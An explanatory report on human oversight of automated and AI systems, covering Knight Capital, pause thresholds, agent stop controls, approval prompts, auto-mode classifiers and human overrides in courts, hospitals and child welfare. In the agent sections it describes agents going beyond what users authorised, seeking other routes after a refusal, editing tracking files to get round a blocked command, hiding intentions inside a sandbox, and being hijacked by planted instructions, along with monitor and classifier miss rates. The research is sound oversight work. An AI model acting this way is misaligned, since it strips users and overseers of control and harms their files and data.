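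A technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one, which still held a disused program. When the market opened at 9:30, the new orders activated that program. It could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

The first warnings had come an hour and a half earlier, at 8:01, when a Knight system began sending staff emails that mentioned an error in the disused program. Nobody acted on the 97 emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

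After the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to the software that sent the orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop them.

Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the disused program on those servers too. Disconnecting from the market first would have limited the damage and given them time to think. The SEC found that Knight's staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

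OpenAI's responders had an explanation for the June alarm and let the test continue, while Knight's engineers kept the system running as they looked for the cause. OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause when they can't explain a serious alarm, which directly addresses Knight's mistake. But half an hour would have been far too long at Knight, where losses averaged more than $10 million a minute, so a deadline for pausing has to suit how fast the system can do damage.

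### The cord on the assembly line

Car factories have made stopping routine. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a loose part or falls behind pulls a cord, called an andon cord, or presses a button. A signal lights up and a team leader comes to help. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, and stops there only if the team leader hasn't fixed the problem.

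The cord avoids several of the problems at OpenAI and Knight. Workers don't need to diagnose the fault or ask permission, and the signal goes straight to somebody who can deal with it. Because most pulls take a team leader a minute or two to handle, workers can report small doubts. They also pull the cord often enough that everybody knows what happens next.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule works in much the same way. An alarm starts a clock, and work stops unless somebody resolves the problem in time. The main difference is that the assembly line stops by itself if nobody acts, while an OpenAI evaluation continues unless somebody pauses it, at least until the automatic termination is ready.

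The comparison is limited because a stopped car stays where it is and a loose bolt is easy to recognise, whereas an agent may have started work on other computers. Factory managers can also discourage workers from pulling the cord by criticising those who do.

### When does an uncertain alarm justify a pause?

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real, and on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real one. Suppose the refund agent's payments rise to three times the normal rate. The employee needs half an hour to find out why, and can pause the agent or leave it running in the meantime.

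A needless pause costs the shop €60 in staff time and annoyed customers. If the alarm is real, leaving the agent running for that half-hour costs €1,200 in wrong refunds. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of a needless pause and H the harm from waiting. On average, pausing costs (1 − p) × C and waiting costs p × H. The cost of pausing counts only when the alarm is false, because the shop would have to pause for a real fault anyway. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

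p > C / (C + H)

Here the threshold is 60 / 1,260, or just under 5%.

| Probability that the alarm is real | Average cost of pausing | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €59 | €24 | Wait |
| 5% | €57 | €60 | Pause, by a small margin |
| 10% | €54 | €120 | Pause |
| 50% | €30 | €600 | Pause |

The shop should therefore pause even if nineteen alarms out of twenty are false, because the nineteen needless pauses cost €1,140, slightly less than the €1,200 saved by the one necessary pause. Many people would still find this rule excessive, and after a dozen false alarms the employee may well conclude that the alarm is broken.

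A shop can also make pausing cheaper. If customers automatically receive a message that their refund will arrive within the hour, a needless pause might cost only €12, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. The assembly-line cord has the same advantage. At Knight, even an expensive pause would have been worth it. If a needless disconnection had cost $1 million, waiting even a minute would have made sense only if the chance of a real fault was below about 9%. Staff who could see billions of dollars of unexplained positions should have put that chance far higher.

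The calculation is harder for an AI company, because nobody knows how likely it is that an odd alarm means the model is dangerous, and much of the harm may fall on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for stopping too high.

### False alarms and drills

The formula treats each alarm separately, but false alarms also affect how people respond to later ones. Knight's staff had learned to ignore a type of email that usually didn't matter. A monitor that pages OpenAI's engineers every night could lead them to ignore it too, even if the formula justifies each page.

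SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor watching the company's internal coding agents covered tens of millions of work sessions over five months and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is six or seven moderate alerts a day, which is manageable for a large company. If the 30-minute rule had applied only to alerts at the highest level, it would not have required any pauses in that time.

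Hacking evaluations would probably trigger many more alarms, since the monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The low figures for coding agents don't measure how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice.

OpenAI's own testers deliberately triggered many of the moderate alerts, and safety and security staff then reviewed the alerts. This tests the monitor and gives staff practice in responding, though reviewing an alert is easier than halting an expensive training run.

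Drills also carry risks. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders to the market. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July when it repaired the package service and restarted the tests.

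An AI company could run a safer drill on a harmless evaluation that it doesn't mind losing. Testers would trigger a realistic alarm without warning the staff on call, then measure how long the staff take to pause the right run and confirm that nothing is still running elsewhere.

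## How do users of AI agents approve, refuse and interrupt?

OpenAI's staff could stop their own evaluations at any time, but people who use another company's agent have only the controls that come with the product. Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for these controls in the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Some are chat assistants, some operate a web browser, and some are platforms on which companies build their own agents.

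Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously and have no documented way to do so: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from service. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

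Watching an agent can be just as hard. Ten products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and written reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had documented by the end of 2025 and did not test the controls, so one of the four agents may have an undocumented stop button, and one of the twenty may have a button that leaves commands running, as ConnectOnion's did. The researchers asked the companies for corrections, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

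### Approval gates in a coding agent

Most of the evidence on approval gates comes from coding agents, which ask for permission often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several modes that determine what it may do without asking. The table simplifies the description in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
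| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Read and explore, but change no code until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a second AI model |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no checks |

When a programmer using Claude Code in manual mode asks it to fix a shop's checkout page, the agent can read the code freely but must wait for her approval before it edits a file, runs a program or downloads anything. Each time, she can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. She can also write rules that block particular tools in every mode, including bypass mode.

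A refusal blocks only the requested action. The agent still has its task and may look for another way to complete it, so a programmer who refuses to let it delete a test database may next see a request to empty the tables one by one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that products let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Plan mode comes close to this, since a user who rejects a plan can explain what to change before the agent has changed any code. A refusal also helps only if the gate holds back everything it should, and Khan found that in many frameworks it does not.

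### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people use these controls. It compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, and analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions to see when people or the agent stopped the work. It also examined nearly a million tool calls made by other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. A Claude model classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

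Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interrupts also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the fact that users interrupted 9% of turns doesn't show that they were watching the other 91%. It also matters why they interrupted.

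| Why users interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
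| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons for interrupting an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of reasons when they surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. 65% cited the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, and 34% cited it being about to run a risky or destructive command. Users seem to interrupt mainly to keep the work on track, and an interruption can come too late to stop a quick action.

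On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. As in the off-switch game, an agent that is wrongly certain of what the user wants has no reason to ask.

The data come from one company, and the findings about experience come from one product, Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have approved every step only because they hadn't yet changed the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

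Anthropic has an interest in the result, since an agent that works unattended is a more attractive product. The study advises governments not to require human approval of every action, on the grounds that this would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data show that many users give up step-by-step approval. But it didn't compare how much harm occurred under each style of supervision, so it can't show that watching is as safe as approving each action.

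### What a high acceptance rate leaves open

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. They may well do so, but the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to establish it.

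Suppose 2,000 requests reach a programmer, of which 1,900 are harmless and 100 harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Acceptance rate | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1,900 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Refuses one request in twenty at random | 1,805 | 95 | 95% | 5% |
| Approves everything | 1,900 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

The first two reviewers have the same acceptance rate, although one catches every harmful request and the other almost none. In real work, probably far fewer than 5% of requests are harmful. If one in a thousand were, a reviewer who refused every harmful request and no others would accept 99.9%, and most of the refusals behind the 93% figure would be for reasons other than safety.

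Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. This suggests that they read the plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

Planting errors, as the EDPS checklist recommends, can reveal which reviewers are careless. Researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because someone who refuses every request also refuses every harmful one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines decisions on both harmful and harmless requests. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each ruled on twelve requests using one of four approval screens.

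### Tests with planted requests

Anthropic reports a much larger test, run through a research vendor, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The vendor recorded how each tester responded.

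Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, the reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Neither the testers nor the reviewer stopped the other 110.

These testers had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk, and they were presumably keen to finish. Both factors would lower the refusal rate. A full comparison would also need the number of harmless commands the automated reviewer blocked in this test, which Anthropic doesn't report.

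Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did better than Anthropic's testers. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. The 34 people who ruled on every action approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond what the agent should have done, and refused the rest, about 60%. The counts imply that each person faced seven such actions, and a reviewer has good reason to stay alert when more than a third of requests are bad. Anthropic's testers met a single bad request in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to how rare such requests are in real work. The two experiments also used different kinds of bad action, which may explain part of the gap.

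In the same experiment, people who set rules in advance did worse than people who decided on each action as it came up. In the first sample of participants, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Salerno and colleagues add that people set most of their rules to "ask", so those actions still triggered the prompts that the rules were meant to replace.

### Why people approve without reading

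Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the permissions questions in the survey that followed, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The planted-command test suggests that fewer than 48% actually read requests carefully.

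Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the others it was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The reasons for these patterns can't be determined from the survey, but the patterns make it doubtful that warning people about the risks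 would be enough.

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. The paper analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

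Many users turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Most of those rules are so broad that they permit almost anything, for example by allowing every command that starts with "python".

For the refund agent, this is another reason to require approval only for large refunds. The prompt should also show the effect ("pay €180 to a customer who has had four refunds this month") instead of the instruction to the payment software. Wu and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, such as reading passwords or changing live systems.

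### How auto mode replaces the human reviewer

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a classifier, a second AI model with the single job of allowing or blocking actions, takes the user's place at the gate. Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take:

1. Reading and searching files pass without a check, as do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
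2. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass, because the programmer can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so a persuasive excuse can't influence its decision. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

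The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case at more length. Anthropic measured the check's errors on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager, meaning that it tried to do something harmful beyond what the user had authorised.

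| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

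When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. A needless block therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't take up the user's attention as a needless prompt would.

### Is the classifier safer than a person?

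The argument for auto mode is that if people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocks 89%, the classifier is the better reviewer, even with its mistakes. Its block rate also stayed the same however long the session was. For the many people who had turned off all checks, any working classifier is an improvement.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and because a model graded the harm.

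The main argument against auto mode is that its classifier's error rate depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but not how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Over a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. When an agent couldn't use the usual command to clean up old resources, it often edited the files that keep track of them, with the same effect. Even among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

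Ji and colleagues say their test doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary requests are rarely as ambiguous as those in the test. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then. In a later exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But the second route looks like a lasting weakness, because it depends on edits being able to wait for later review, and they can't if the edited file controls something outside the project.

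In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but he worries about what the classifier still lets through. It missed 11% of the planted commands. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package before running the tests. The download looks like a normal step, but the second package steals the user's data. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

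Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it was meant for people who had turned the prompts off. But in August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, but a careful reviewer who had relied on the old default now has to switch back to manual mode. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The planted-command test suggests that such careful reviewers are rare, so the new default probably protects most users better. This would be easier to judge if Anthropic published how the most careful testers performed.

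### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

Other developers have made the same change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar feature in the code editor Cursor, where it is now the default for new users.

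| | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the review | 9,280 of 10,000 | Most, because allowlists or a sandbox cover them |
| Reviewed actions that the classifier blocks | 7 of 720 | About 4% |
| How often the user has to step in | 3 times in 10,000 actions | At least once in about 7% of chats |

In manual mode, all 720 Codex actions would have interrupted the user. After four of the seven blocks, Codex found a safer way to continue without asking anyone. These figures are an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, which notes that the proportions vary with the task and sandbox settings.

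Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code users approve. That rate alone doesn't show how careful the reviewer is, but it also blocked 90.3% of the invented cases of overeager behaviour in a test by OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox unseen, or make a request that looks innocent.

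## When people can overrule an AI's recommendation, do they improve the result?

Coding agents ask for permission to act, but in hospitals, courts and public agencies, AI more often recommends a decision that a person can follow or override. As with approval prompts, the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides are right. To find out, someone has to establish what the correct decision would have been.

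### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose the refund agent only recommends what to do, and 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An employee reviews all 1,000. She corrects 12 of the wrong ones (60%) but also overturns 49 of the 980 right ones (5%). Including the 8 errors she misses, the shop makes 57 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if it had followed every recommendation.

Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones she corrects, and s the share of right ones she spoils. Her overrides reduce the number of errors when

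w × c > (1 − w) × s

If 2% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, the reviewer improves the result only if she is more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one. If she corrects 60% of the wrong ones, she must spoil fewer than about 1.2% of the right ones. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of her overrides must be right, but only 12 of her 61 are.

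The same employee would do more good with a worse agent:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong decisions after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

So an overseer who improves the results of an early version may make them worse after an upgrade, without changing how she works.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often wrong. The 12 repairs would outweigh the 49 spoiled decisions if each repair prevented more than about four times the harm that a spoiled decision caused. A hospital might accept that exchange if the repairs caught missed brain bleeds and the spoiled decisions led to unnecessary second scans.

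### Medication alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not machine learning, but they are the best-documented case of people overruling a computer. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%.

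Override rates this high may be close to correct. The review describes a medical centre that showed staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved clinically insignificant. A doctor who never made a mistake would have overridden 92% of them. The danger was that staff had to spot the about four alerts per admission that mattered among the other 44. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by 75%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that are correct.

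An alert can also be correct but irrelevant to a particular patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) therefore judged an alert's content separately from its relevance to the patient when they evaluated alerts at a German university hospital (*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*).

Doctors sometimes override alerts because of something they know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before and about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would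 tolerate it again.

Overrides can also reveal a broken alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that asks doctors to check a new patient's home medications. It appears if a doctor opens the process before the pharmacist has finished, so doctors are right to dismiss it.

### Child-welfare staff who received faulty scores

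A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when a recommendation is wrong. Since August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline has used a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 according to the predicted risk to the children. If the predicted risk of a child having to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the call a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. For a time, the tool miscalculated some inputs, for example by reading a zero where the family had a history, and so displayed some wrong scores.

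*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores displayed for 11,802 referrals with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the staff had chosen well.

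The staff could still see the county's records and had heard the call, so the fault affected only one of their sources of information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who have only watched a machine.

The study is limited because the corrected score is itself only a prediction and most of the miscalculations were small. Staff may also have given more weight to what the caller said without noticing that anything was wrong with the score.

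In a follow-up, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been had the county followed the algorithm alone. But introducing the tool had not reduced the existing disparities.

Two randomised trials have since tested similar tools. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm for some of 4,681 cases, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers also subjected Black children to less surveillance. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

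These results strongly support giving staff a score. They don't show that staff improve on the score, because neither trial compared them with an algorithm whose recommendations took effect automatically.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes that comparison for bail, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

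Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct regardless of her skill. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct of those people with the misconduct expected from the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky.

The second figure is hard to estimate, because nobody knows what the people a judge detained would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how such defendants behave when free. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if all of these defendants were released.

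The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases, so nobody could have told them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached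 more importance to race, while the better judges looked at mental health, drug use and money. The judges' age, politics and experience made little difference, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results come from one city and one algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research on judges, including the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment in court. The trial covered 1,891 cases and tested a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. But another analysis found that the tool's recommendations alone were less accurate than unaided judges' decisions and needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail, so people overriding a tool like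 this have far more errors to correct.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show little sign of automation bias. In Virginia, sentencing recommendations influenced judges less over time. The judges in these studies mostly err by trusting their own impressions too much.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to catch discrimination. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment.

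The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI did not consider either attribute. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with help from one of these systems or neither. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

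The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic one that it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed both kinds equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

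Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so the power to override introduced their own bias and did not stop an AI's bias from affecting decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override.

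Each choice in the experiment took a few clicks and involved a few euros. A recruiter who has to work with the person she hires may look at applicants more closely, but if hundreds apply, she will have less time for each one than the experiment suggests.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

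The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same screen and equally accurate AI for different tasks, illustrates this well:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
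| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. By the condition above, people had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one to improve the result. They did this in the bird task but not in the review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

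Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the results closely match the earlier, mostly manual analysis, which makes the overall pattern more credible.

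As AI improves, it will outperform people at a growing number of tasks, and in those tasks, giving a person the final say has tended to make the result worse. But the experiments measured accuracy, speed or quality on set tasks. They don't capture rare failures like the fault in Allegheny County, where a person may prevent a great deal of harm at once.

### Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he writes that the evidence suggests they can't. Requiring oversight still makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to overrule it.

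Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

The bail and hiring studies support his claim about people's abilities, though the Allegheny staff are a clear exception. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because that would require knowing which systems governments would have rejected without the promise of a human reviewer. Several replies accept much of his evidence but propose improving the overseers.

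If a tenth of judges beat the algorithm, a court could let only those judges override it, but they are hard to identify. The average judge in the bail study had about 600 cases, and Angelova and colleagues still found their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to tell reliably who was good. An employer with a few dozen decisions per recruiter could not identify its good recruiters from ordinary records.

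Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to recognize which facts the algorithm doesn't use predict misconduct, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Practice alone may not be enough, since researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations after several rounds.

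Public pressure makes people more careful to avoid blame, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, and the judges returned to their previous behavior soon after the election.

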